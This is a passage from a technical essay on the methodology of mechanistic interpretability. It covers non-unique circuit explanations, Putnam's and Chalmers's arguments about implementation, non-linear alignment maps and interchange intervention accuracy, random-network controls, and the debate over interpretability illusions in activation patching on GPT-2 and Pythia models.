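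One remedy is to test whether a circuit is necessary as well as sufficient, by disabling it and leaving the rest of the network intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for all 75 of their circuits. Accuracy fell to zero in 69 and below 0.5% in the other six. The XOR circuits did not have to pass this test, and some might have failed it. In the example with two units that both carry the answer, neither is necessary.

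Méloux and colleagues discuss several stricter criteria. The obvious one is to choose the circuit with the fewest parts, but this still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. They are more hopeful about causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all the network's states and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They also recommend requiring an explanation to pass many kinds of test. These requirements would rule out many of the 45,543 interpretations, but the copying experiment gives little reason to expect that only one would remain.

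### Different circuits for the same copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses different mechanisms to copy rare and common words. They sorted words into four bands by frequency, added a fifth condition with words from all the bands, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of the five models, using fresh words each time. Each of the 75 circuits kept much of its model's accuracy.

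In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of all the connections found in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than from word frequency. In the smallest model, the figures were 76% for different bands and 80% for the same band.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where the search had found them and by 73 points on the others, so connections found only for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. A circuit also did about as well on new examples from its own band as on the examples drawn alongside it.

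In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. With these included, the connections found in just one band added almost no accuracy. The search seems to select among interchangeable routes, and a small change in the examples can change which ones it selects.

To check that their method could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small transformers on an invented task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from memory. Disabling components had already shown that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and the method detected the difference. That success makes their negative result for word frequency more convincing, although the result doesn't rule out small effects or differences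 inside a single component.

The claim that the circuits share one mechanism can be true of the types of attention head they use, even though claims about their exact connections are true of only some circuits. The core contains an unusually large share of two types of head that earlier researchers had linked to copying. One type attends to the preceding word, and the other uses this to find the earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what came next. Yet in the largest model the core alone kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, so the connections common to all conditions are not enough to explain the behavior. Accuracy also depended on how the core was run. It rose by another 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the core's components, as most circuit studies do.

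### How much uniqueness an explanation needs

Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism hold that several explanations of one thing can all be correct because they answer different questions or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues try to exclude this reply by fixing the question and the method of simplification in advance. This works only in part, because one interpretation may place a threshold low and another high, and these are different simplifications of the same three-level unit. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which physicists use and which posit different basic quantities but yield identical predictions.

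A more practical response is to require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it, so many explanations could be acceptable at once. This seems reasonable for a researcher who wants to know which edit will have a given effect. But even this standard would exclude some interpretations of the XOR circuit, because an engineer who relied on the wrong rule for the output unit would get the opposite of the intended result from an edit. If we state what an explanation is for, we can also see which disagreements we can ignore.

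Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more demanding standard. They hold that a network that generalises to inputs it never saw in training contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its learned internal structure. They call this the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer match the network's. A circuit or formula that only produces the right outputs does not meet this standard.

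The definition gives researchers something to measure, and it helps with the XOR circuit. A formula yields only 0s and 1s, so it can't exactly match a unit with three levels. Describing the first unit as a count of the 1s in the input would match it better than "not both" or "neither". But the definition presupposes a way of turning a formula's values into activations, and there were many ways to do that in the XOR experiment.

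Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their belief that there is an ur-explanation to find on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which says that a theory's success in predicting new observations would be miraculous if the theory were far from the truth. They apply the argument twice in a longer version of the paper. First, a network that predicts new data very well must have captured some real structure in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and its variables respond properly to interventions, it is probably close to the network's own explanation.

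Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is also unique, but this doesn't follow. The argument gives a reason to believe that a successful explanation gets something right, and several explanations can each do that. The causal graphs M and M* both predict what happens in the equality network, which is no miracle, because each can be translated into the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that an XOR network with four possible inputs is a poor test of their view because it has nothing to generalise to. The Pythia models do generalise, and their shared copying mechanism gives the view some support, at least for coarse descriptions.

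Faithfulness can't be the only standard for an explanation. A complete record of a network's arithmetic on an input matches every activation perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this explanation as always available and rarely illuminating. They want an explanation that is also compact and useful, and they accept that the best one depends on what the reader already understands and wants to do. So on their account, there can be a fact about how well an explanation fits a network without one explanation being best for everyone.

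### Comparing families of networks

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* responds to Méloux and colleagues by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper treats comparisons between single circuits as ill defined, because one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation can fit many circuits.

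The researchers estimate this for two models without specifying either model's algorithm. They make variants of each model that should preserve its interpretation, for example by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model. Activations count as closer if a linear map converts one set into the other with less error. The score is 0 if variants of the same model are always closer to each other, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, in which case the comparison doesn't distinguish the two models.

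The first test used a task with known answers, in which a network receives ten numbers and decides whether they are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Six programs for the task were written as transformers, four that sort the list and two that use counting to detect repeats. Each program had 100 variants, and all 600 networks were more than 96% accurate. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so internal activity distinguished the two approaches even though they behave almost identically.

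They then compared language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. The scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a much larger one.

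For the language models, however, the method requires a known circuit, because researchers create the variants by altering whatever lies outside it. In a network with 85 perfect circuits, a component outside one circuit may lie inside another, so the choice of circuit affects which variants they generate. The score also shows only that two models are alike, so researchers can't use it to choose among several explanations of either model.

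The definition of equivalence helps determine which explanations are rivals, but the answer still depends on which alignment maps are permitted, as it did for M and M*.

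## Mapping any algorithm onto a rock or an untrained language model

The hand-built equality network implements both M and M* because one lossless map takes its activations to M and another takes them to M*. If researchers may use any map, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Philosophers faced this problem long before interpretability research, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Many of them were interested in functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to run the right program. If every object runs every program, functionalism can't explain why people have minds and rocks don't.

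### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argues in the appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary open system, meaning any object that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next one. The simplest kind has no inputs, so its starting state fixes the whole run. A traffic light that turns from red to green to amber and back to red is an example. For this automaton and a rock, the argument goes as follows:

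1. Write down six minutes of the automaton's run: red, green, amber, red, green, amber.
2. Divide six minutes of the rock's history into one-minute stretches, and call the rock's exact physical condition in each stretch r1, r2 and so on up to r6.
3. Light, heat and gravity from outside keep changing the rock, so it never repeats a condition, and r1 to r6 are all different.
4. Define "red" as "r1 or r4", "green" as "r2 or r5", and "amber" as "r3 or r6".
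5. Under these definitions, the rock goes through red, green, amber, red, green, amber. The laws of nature and the rock's surroundings determine each condition from the one before, so the rock's being red brings about its being green.

The third step is essential because if the rock were in the same condition in the first two minutes, that condition would have to count as both red and green. Since the rock never repeats a condition, we can regroup r1 to r6 to match any other automaton for as long as we like.

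Automata with inputs and outputs are harder to find in a rock, because a rock doesn't produce the required outputs in response to inputs. For these automata, Putnam concludes only that an object with a given input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, it makes no sense to ask which of those automata the object really runs.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claims that some pattern in the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so by the usual definition the wall is running WordStar. He concludes that whether something runs a program depends on an observer's interpretation and isn't a physical fact about it. This conclusion seems too strong, because a laptop would then run WordStar only in the sense that the wall does, and we couldn't explain why only the laptop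 is useful for writing a letter.

### Runs that did not happen

Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails because it covers only the run that took place. Suppose the traffic light has a button for pedestrians and nobody presses it during the six minutes. If somebody had pressed it, the light would have turned red. We defined the rock's "red" and "green" only for conditions that occurred, so the definitions imply nothing about what would have happened otherwise. If a cloud had passed over the rock in the second minute, the rock would have been in a condition we had not labelled.

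Requiring the match to hold for other possible runs as well is still too weak. Chalmers shows that for automata without inputs, any object with a clock and a dial would meet this requirement. The clock moves reliably through new states whatever else happens, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. We let each dial setting stand for a different starting state, and label each combination of dial setting and clock reading with the state the automaton would have reached by then. The labels are correct for every possible start, but only because we worked out the automaton's runs ourselves and used the results as labels.

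Chalmers therefore also requires the match to hold part by part. Geiger and colleagues describe his proposal using a *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of values instead of a single label. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate part for each value, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror the automaton's rules. In the traffic light, one part records the colour and another records whether someone has pressed the button, and changing the second must affect what the first does next. An automaton with 100 yes-or-no values has about 10^30 states, and its rules must hold for all of them. Nobody has reason to think that the parts of a rock interact in this way.

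Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton executing one program on one input. He uses this claim, which is weaker than Putnam's, against the idea that running a program could produce conscious experience. If two systems go through the same states, he finds it hard to see how transitions that neither made could give experience to only one. This objection matters little for interpretability. Researchers want to know what a network would do on other inputs and after edits, so an explanation that covers only one run fails.

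Chalmers's reply leaves open the more relevant question of what may count as a part. If we can define parts as freely as Putnam defined "red", the requirement excludes very little. Geiger and colleagues treat this as the question of which maps between a system and an algorithm to admit. They warn that lax standards would also lead us to attribute too many representations to a system, because what an inner state represents depends partly on which algorithm the system runs.

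### A theorem about networks that solve a task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when any alignment map is allowed. The map may be any function, however complicated, that loses no information. The permitted edits are interchange interventions, including ones that copy a value from a run that was itself edited. The paper proves that under five assumptions, some alignment map makes the network agree with the algorithm after every such edit, whatever the network and whatever the algorithm. The assumptions are:

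- **The inputs are countable**, so that we could put them in a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
- **Each input leaves a distinct activation in every layer**, so no layer loses information about which input the network received.
- **Every output remains reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer, with no ties.
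- **The network is large enough** to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- **The network solves the task**, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm on every unedited input.

The researchers prove that the second assumption, that different inputs produce different activations, almost certainly holds for a transformer with random starting weights, provided that its numbers have unlimited precision. This is not obvious, because a unit that computes max(0, …) gives 0 for every negative input, so different inputs could end up with the same activations. The researchers also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

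### How the map supplies the answers

An invented network for XOR shows how the proof works. Its inner layer has two units, u and v. Unit u is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1, and −1 otherwise. The network outputs 1 when u is positive. Unit v has a different value for each input pair (A, B): 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1).

We want to match this network to two different algorithms. One stores A and then checks whether A differs from B. The other stores "A or B" and outputs 1 if that value is 1 and A and B aren't both 1.

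First, we rewrite the activation for input number k as the pair (k, k). The first coordinate stands for the stored variable, and the second is the spare. Each coordinate identifies the input, so we can read the stored variable for either algorithm from the first. For example, A is 0 when the first coordinate is 1 or 2, and 1 when it is 3 or 4.

Next, we copy the first coordinate from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), which gives the pair (3, 2). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can choose which values of u and v it stands for. The first algorithm now has A = 1 from one run and B = 1 from the other, so it predicts 0. To match it, we let (3, 2) stand for u = −1 and v = 32, which makes the network output 0. (Any unused value would do in place of 32.) The second algorithm has "A or B" = 1, and the inputs of the run we edited aren't both 1, so it predicts 1. To match this algorithm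 instead, we let (3, 2) stand for u = 1 and v = 32.

We make this choice for all twelve mixed pairs. Three of them are:

| Run edited | First coordinate from | Pair | u, v if the network stores A | u, v if it stores "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | −1, 32 | 1, 32 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | 1, 14 | −1, 14 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 1, 41 | 1, 41 |

Both algorithms now have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The two maps agree on every ordinary run and differ only in what they write into the network after an edit. To build each map, we had to work out the algorithm's answer for every mixed pair, while the network only reads the sign of u.

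The general proof follows the same plan. There are more real numbers than inputs, even if the list of inputs is endless, so we can choose coordinates so that each one alone identifies the input. For every mixed combination, we work out what the algorithm would answer and pick an activation from which the later layers give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Small changes to it don't alter the answer, so infinitely many nearby activations also work, and every combination can have its own. The proof then moves to the next layer, where the spare unit carries a record of everything the algorithm has computed so far.

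The limited precision of real networks hardly affects the argument in practice. A layer of sixteen 32-bit units has 2^512 possible states, far more than any experiment could need for its mixed combinations.

### Distinct activations and the rock that never repeats

The assumption that each input produces a distinct activation plays the same role as Putnam's assumption that the rock is never in the same condition twice. Both let us choose any labels we like without having to give one activation or condition two different labels. If two inputs produced the same activation but the algorithm's stored variable had a different value for each, no map from activations to values could give both.

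But distinct activations alone would give a match only for ordinary runs. The theorem also covers what would happen after edits, and it gives each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, so it seems to meet both of Chalmers's requirements, which Putnam's rock didn't. To do this, it needs the third assumption and many activations that no input produces. We labelled the rock's conditions after they had occurred, but we can write any activation into a network, so we can choose in advance what each edit will do.

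Chalmers could answer that coordinates aren't parts, since each one may depend on every unit in the layer in a complicated way. The construction fails if a part must be a group of whole units, but this restriction would also exclude the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns. Ruling out rotations in advance would mean rejecting the explanation that best predicted the effects of edits in the trained equality network.

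The fifth assumption also has a counterpart in Putnam, who concluded that an object with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Similarly, if any map is allowed, a network that gives the right answers implements every algorithm that gives those answers. Saying that it implements a particular algorithm then adds nothing to saying that it gives the right answers, and examining the network's internals can't reveal any more.

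The theorem doesn't affect edit claims. In the XOR example, writing u = −1 and v = 32 makes the network answer 0 under either map. Structure claims also still have definite truth values, but if we allow every map, "this network implements that algorithm" is nearly always true and therefore useless for telling networks apart.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

Proving that a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it, so the researchers trained alignment maps of three kinds. An *identity map* leaves the activations unchanged, and a search assigns whole units to each variable. An *orthogonal map* rotates or reflects the activations, as in DAS. The third kind is a reversible network, which splits the activations into two halves and repeatedly changes one half by an amount computed from the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes the changes, so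 the map loses no information, even though it can be far from linear.

They first returned to the hierarchical equality task, using four numbers to represent each object and a network with three layers of sixteen units. With orthogonal maps, the IIA for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer, much as in the original DAS experiment. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier result therefore shows where a *linear* map can recover the equalities, not where the network stores them before combining them.

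The most complex non-linear maps also reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. Guessing would give about 50%.

One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, had an IIA of about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspected that their reversible network was too small to learn the map that the theorem describes. When they trained it on only 1,000 examples, it reached more than 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 it couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. In the third layer, the closest activations of two inputs with the same equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose equalities differed. The activations contain the information about the first object, but a map has to make extremely fine distinctions to use it. So even with non-linear maps, some algorithms are harder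 to match than others when the map's size is limited.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name, as in the example of Anna and Tom. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The researchers intervened on the middle layer and treated half of its dimensions as this variable.

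Only the two larger models learn to do this task. Yet with non-linear maps, models of all four sizes had perfect IIA before any training. After training, the two smaller models still couldn't do the task but could also be matched, though less accurately. When the experiment was repeated on five other versions of the largest model, trained from different random starting points, it usually found perfect alignments, but it found none in one version.

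These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Applying an alignment map and then undoing it, with no edit in between, leaves the activations unchanged. No map can therefore correct an untrained model's answers on ordinary prompts, and the algorithm isn't a true abstraction of the model. But IIA measures accuracy only on runs with edits. A model that does no better than guessing on unedited inputs can have a perfect IIA because the researchers trained the map on a million examples of the algorithm's answers, and the map inserts activations that produce the right names. A report of a high IIA should at least include the network's accuracy on unedited inputs, which here would have shown that the model was guessing.

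### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This gives a sensible result for the largest Pythia model. The model begins to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, and the IIA of linear maps rises with its performance. But an eight-layer non-linear map achieves a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The researchers say this inclines them to think that networks store information linearly, but they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes have a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may be learning part of the task.

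An experiment in the paper's appendix is a stronger test because the researchers knew the right answer. A network receives three pairs of objects and should output "yes" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm, *And-Or*, checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, and outputs "yes" if both checks succeed. The other, *And-Or-And*, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and outputs "yes" if either check succeeds.

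The researchers trained one network to store the variables of And-Or in its second layer and another to store those of And-Or-And. They then tried to match both networks to both algorithms:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Alignment map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | linear | perfect | about 75% |
| And-Or-And | non-linear | almost perfect | almost perfect |
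| And-Or | linear | perfect | about 65% |
| And-Or | non-linear | perfect | perfect |

The researchers identified the right algorithm both times with linear maps but couldn't distinguish the two algorithms with non-linear ones. This is good evidence that the choice of map matters in practice. But the experiment favoured linear maps, because the researchers had trained each network to keep the variables in separate groups of units. If the networks had stored the variables in a non-linear form, a linear map might have missed the right algorithm.

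The restriction is therefore justified only if a network stores the relevant information linearly. The paper cites evidence against this for some networks and concepts, such as language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle and numbers as points on a helix. An orthogonal map can still isolate the whole plane that contains a circle, though no single direction would be enough, so these two examples are weaker evidence than the recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly.

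Allowing only linear maps prevents a map from computing the whole algorithm itself, but more than one explanation can still fit, even when the assumption is correct. For example, M and M* both fit the hand-built equality network under rotations. A linear edit can also mislead researchers in other ways.

### Weighing accuracy against complexity

Researchers could prefer algorithms that need simpler maps instead of excluding non-linear maps altogether. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map gives a perfect match from the beginning of training, while maps with one or two layers do so only later. Even if we don't know how the model stores the names, this suggests that training brings the relevant information into a form that the rest of the network can use without the map.

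It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, for example when a linear map gives one algorithm an IIA of 90% and a two-layer map gives another 99%. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, since a sufficiently powerful probe can compute a fact about a sentence instead of finding it in the network. They proposed several remedies, such as checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, or adding up the information needed to describe the probe and to correct its mistakes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that they never agreed on one.

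Any measure of complexity also depends on how we describe the maps, because a function that takes two layers in one kind of network may take eight in another. Pearl's appeal to the "smallest" change that produces a given level of obesity has the same problem. Two maps can also be equally complex. In the invented XOR network, both maps consist of the same coordinates for ordinary runs and a list of twelve further choices, so counting entries gives no reason to prefer either algorithm.

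A researcher can at least report the best IIA for each size of map, so readers can see whether one algorithm does better at every size. This is more informative than a single score, and it makes the claim precise, because "this algorithm has an IIA of 98% under orthogonal maps of the middle layer" is true or false whatever we think about simplicity.

### Testing the map on new names

The map in the proof is a list of answers. The researchers describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data without learning anything that carries over to new data. Testing on new inputs did not expose the map for untrained Pythia models, which got perfect scores on sentences that the map hadn't seen during training.

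Those sentences contained familiar names. In another experiment, the researchers tested the map on names that were not in its training data. They no longer found an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. In the trained model, non-linear maps still had perfect IIA, and linear maps did reasonably well.

This is the paper's clearest difference between the trained and untrained models. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned to produce particular names, while the map for the trained model could rely on something the model does with any name. The difference also fits Geiger and colleagues' proposal to judge explanations by how well they predict new cases.

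But a researcher has to decide which inputs count as new, and the untrained model passed one reasonable test and failed another. Generalisation also doesn't always distinguish between algorithms. In the equality and And-Or experiments, the objects were random lists of numbers, so almost every object in the test data was new. Non-linear maps still reached more than 80% on untrained networks, and they matched And-Or and And-Or-And equally well to networks trained to use only one of them. The maps seem to have learned general rules for comparing objects, which work on new objects whether or not the network uses those rules.

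### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

A control experiment would show how high a method scores when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

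Méloux and colleagues report a similar result for a language model. They gave BERT, an older model often used to classify text, random weights and ran 300 film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks using several other methods, including maps that highlight the important parts of an image and searches for circuits.

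They propose applying each method to both the trained network and copies with random weights, and counting a finding only if the trained network scores clearly higher. When they tested probes this way, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

The trained and untrained versions of the largest Pythia model both have a perfect IIA with non-linear maps and familiar names, so this result provides no evidence about what the model learned. With linear maps, or with non-linear maps and new names, only the trained version has a high IIA, and that difference needs explaining.

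Méloux and colleagues nevertheless call beating a random network "a very low bar". The And-Or experiment shows that a trained network can score higher than a random one for two rival algorithms at once, because both rely on comparisons that training makes easier to recover. A higher score therefore shows that training made a difference, but not that the network runs the algorithm in question.

They argue that researchers should test an explanation against other specific hypotheses about what the network computes. One such test is to try the explanation on a network trained to use a rival algorithm. Under linear maps, And-Or-And has a perfect IIA on the network trained to use it and about 65% on the network trained to use And-Or, so a perfect score is some evidence that a network uses And-Or-And. Under non-linear maps, its IIA is nearly perfect on both networks, so the score is almost no evidence.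 This comparison is harder to make for large language models, because researchers would first have to train a similar model that does the task in a different, known way.

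## Editing a direction in activation space

Even when researchers allow only linear maps, an edit that produces the predicted output may not have changed the feature in question. In the simplest linear edit, a researcher picks one direction in activation space, measures the activation's position along it in two runs, and copies the value from one run into the other. If the direction carries the subject's grammatical number, the verb should then change. But the verb can change for other reasons, and since 2023 researchers have argued about whether such a result is an illusion.

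### A direction between two idle units

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a small network that copies its input. From an input x it computes three hidden values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. Its output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The output formula omits h1, and its h2 term is 0 on every input, so h3 alone seems to determine the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in values from a run on 5:

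| What we copy | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| the position along (1, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) points equally along h1 and h2, so the position along it depends on their sum, which is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second. To raise the sum by 4 without moving perpendicular to this direction, we add 2 to each unit, just as the smallest edit to the invented total S = h1 + h2 split the change equally. Since h2 is now 2, the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. For any pair of inputs, the same procedure makes the output equal to the second input.

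The edit works because patching along a direction that mixes h1 and h2 turns a difference in h1 into a change in h2. The value of h1 differs between the two runs but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it "causally disconnected". They call h2 "dormant" because its value never differs between runs, although it can affect the output. They regard the result as an interpretability illusion. The output changes as if we had edited the feature, but they think the edit has activated a pathway that the network doesn't use.

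### Name order in GPT-2

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. According to Wang and colleagues, who had already studied how the model does this, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to pick the other name. The MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each word position separately, lies between these two groups. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

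Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction for name order in the MLP and a second direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, aiming to make the model give the wrong name. In the table below, a reduction of 100% means the model's margin for the right name fell to zero.

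| What they copied | Reduction in the margin | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction, minus the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction, minus the part that the name-picking heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

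The results for the MLP resemble those for the toy network. Copying the whole activation slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name, while copying one direction inside it removes nearly half the margin. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappears. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the corresponding part makes little difference, and they consider that direction faithful to the model's computation.

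The direction in the MLP still worked when the researchers tested it on sentences with new names, objects and wording, so it was not simply fitted to the examples used to find it. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is good evidence that a successful patch needn't reveal anything the MLP has learned.

### The reply about preferred directions

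Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such directions as discoveries about how the network spreads information over many units. They argue mainly that directions everyone accepts also fail the test of removing the ignored part.

They apply the test to h3 in the toy network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of the h3 direction that these weights respond to is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction, so h3 counts as an illusion by this test. The same calculation for (1, 1, 0), the supposedly illusory direction, gives 2.6, which is a better result than h3's.

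In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1 and that this would make the loss larger. Their arithmetic seems wrong. After rescaling, both directions leave the same remainder, which points along (0, 2, 1), and patching along it gives the full output of 5. Both h3 and (1, 1, 0) therefore pass the rescaled test, so neither version of the test separates the two directions in the toy network. The failure is less serious for GPT-2, where the next weights respond to hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

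The more general objection is that linear algebra has no preferred basis (set of directions to use as coordinates). Wu and colleagues point out that the toy network can be seen as computing x − x + x. The direction (1, 1, 0) and h3 each contribute a copy of the input x to the output, and the direction (1, −1, 0) contributes −x, which cancels one of the copies.

We can take the objection further and reverse the roles of the two directions. Let P = h1 + h2, Q = h1 − h2 + 2·h3 and R = h1 − h2 − h3. These three quantities measure positions along directions at right angles to one another, and the output equals P − R. On an input x, P is x, Q is 3x and R is 0. Someone who uses these coordinates would say that P carries the input to the output, that Q is disconnected, and that R is dormant. The two edits then look like this:

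| Edit to the run on 1 | h1, h2, h3 | P, Q, R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 1 |
| along (1, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 5 |
| h3 set to 5 | 1, 0, 5 | 1, 11, −4 | 5 |

In the new coordinates, patching along (1, 1, 0) changes only P, while setting h3 to 5 activates the dormant R. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the labels in the toy network are artificial and that a rotation gives the illusory direction the role of h3. They add that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

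This answer has some force. The toy network is linear, so nothing in its behaviour favours its three units over P, Q and R. But GPT-2's MLP is a separate part of the program, and the result of copying its whole activation doesn't depend on which directions we use to describe it. That result is an edit claim, and it shows that the difference the MLP normally carries between the two sentences doesn't push the model towards the other name. However, we can't tell from it whether the MLP contains an unused pathway or two active ones that cancel. Makelov and colleagues describe these as equivalent views of the phenomenon. They prefer to call it an illusion because the cancelling view implies that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of perfectly cancelling signals, which they find implausible.

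Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. They judge a proposed algorithm by how well it lets researchers control the network's behaviour, measured by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The model gets 91.6% of the sentences right, yet patching the MLP direction switches at most 4.2% of its answers. They regard this as a failure to find anything, since their own studies have reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share one job, so a component matters if patching it removes half the margin, even if that doesn't change the answer. In a separate task, they found MLP directions that did switch the answer, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, although copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

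Wu and colleagues establish that a direction can overlap with ignored dimensions without being spurious, and that the toy network can't settle which direction is real. Makelov and colleagues establish that controlling the output with a direction doesn't show where the feature is represented. If someone only wants to change the model's answer, the direction in the MLP is useful as far as it works. The claim that the MLP passes information about name order to later layers goes further, and the whole-activation result counts against it. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the original paper, so the disagreement may have narrowed.

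### When a part does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues trust has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. To explain such excesses, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, divide a state into parts that lie at right angles to one another and consider patching each part separately. They prove that, to a first approximation, the sum of these separate effects equals the effect of patching the whole state. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

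In the toy network, patching along one direction can change the output twice as much as copying the whole state. Copying the whole state from the run on 5 raises the output from 1 to 5, a change of 4. Patching along (1, 1, 1) adds 8/3 to every unit and raises the output from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The directions at right angles to (1, 1, 1) have a combined effect of −4, which accounts for the difference. A training procedure that rewards the largest effect would therefore select (1, 1, 1) over h3, even though (1, 1, 1) is not a better description of how the network copies its input.

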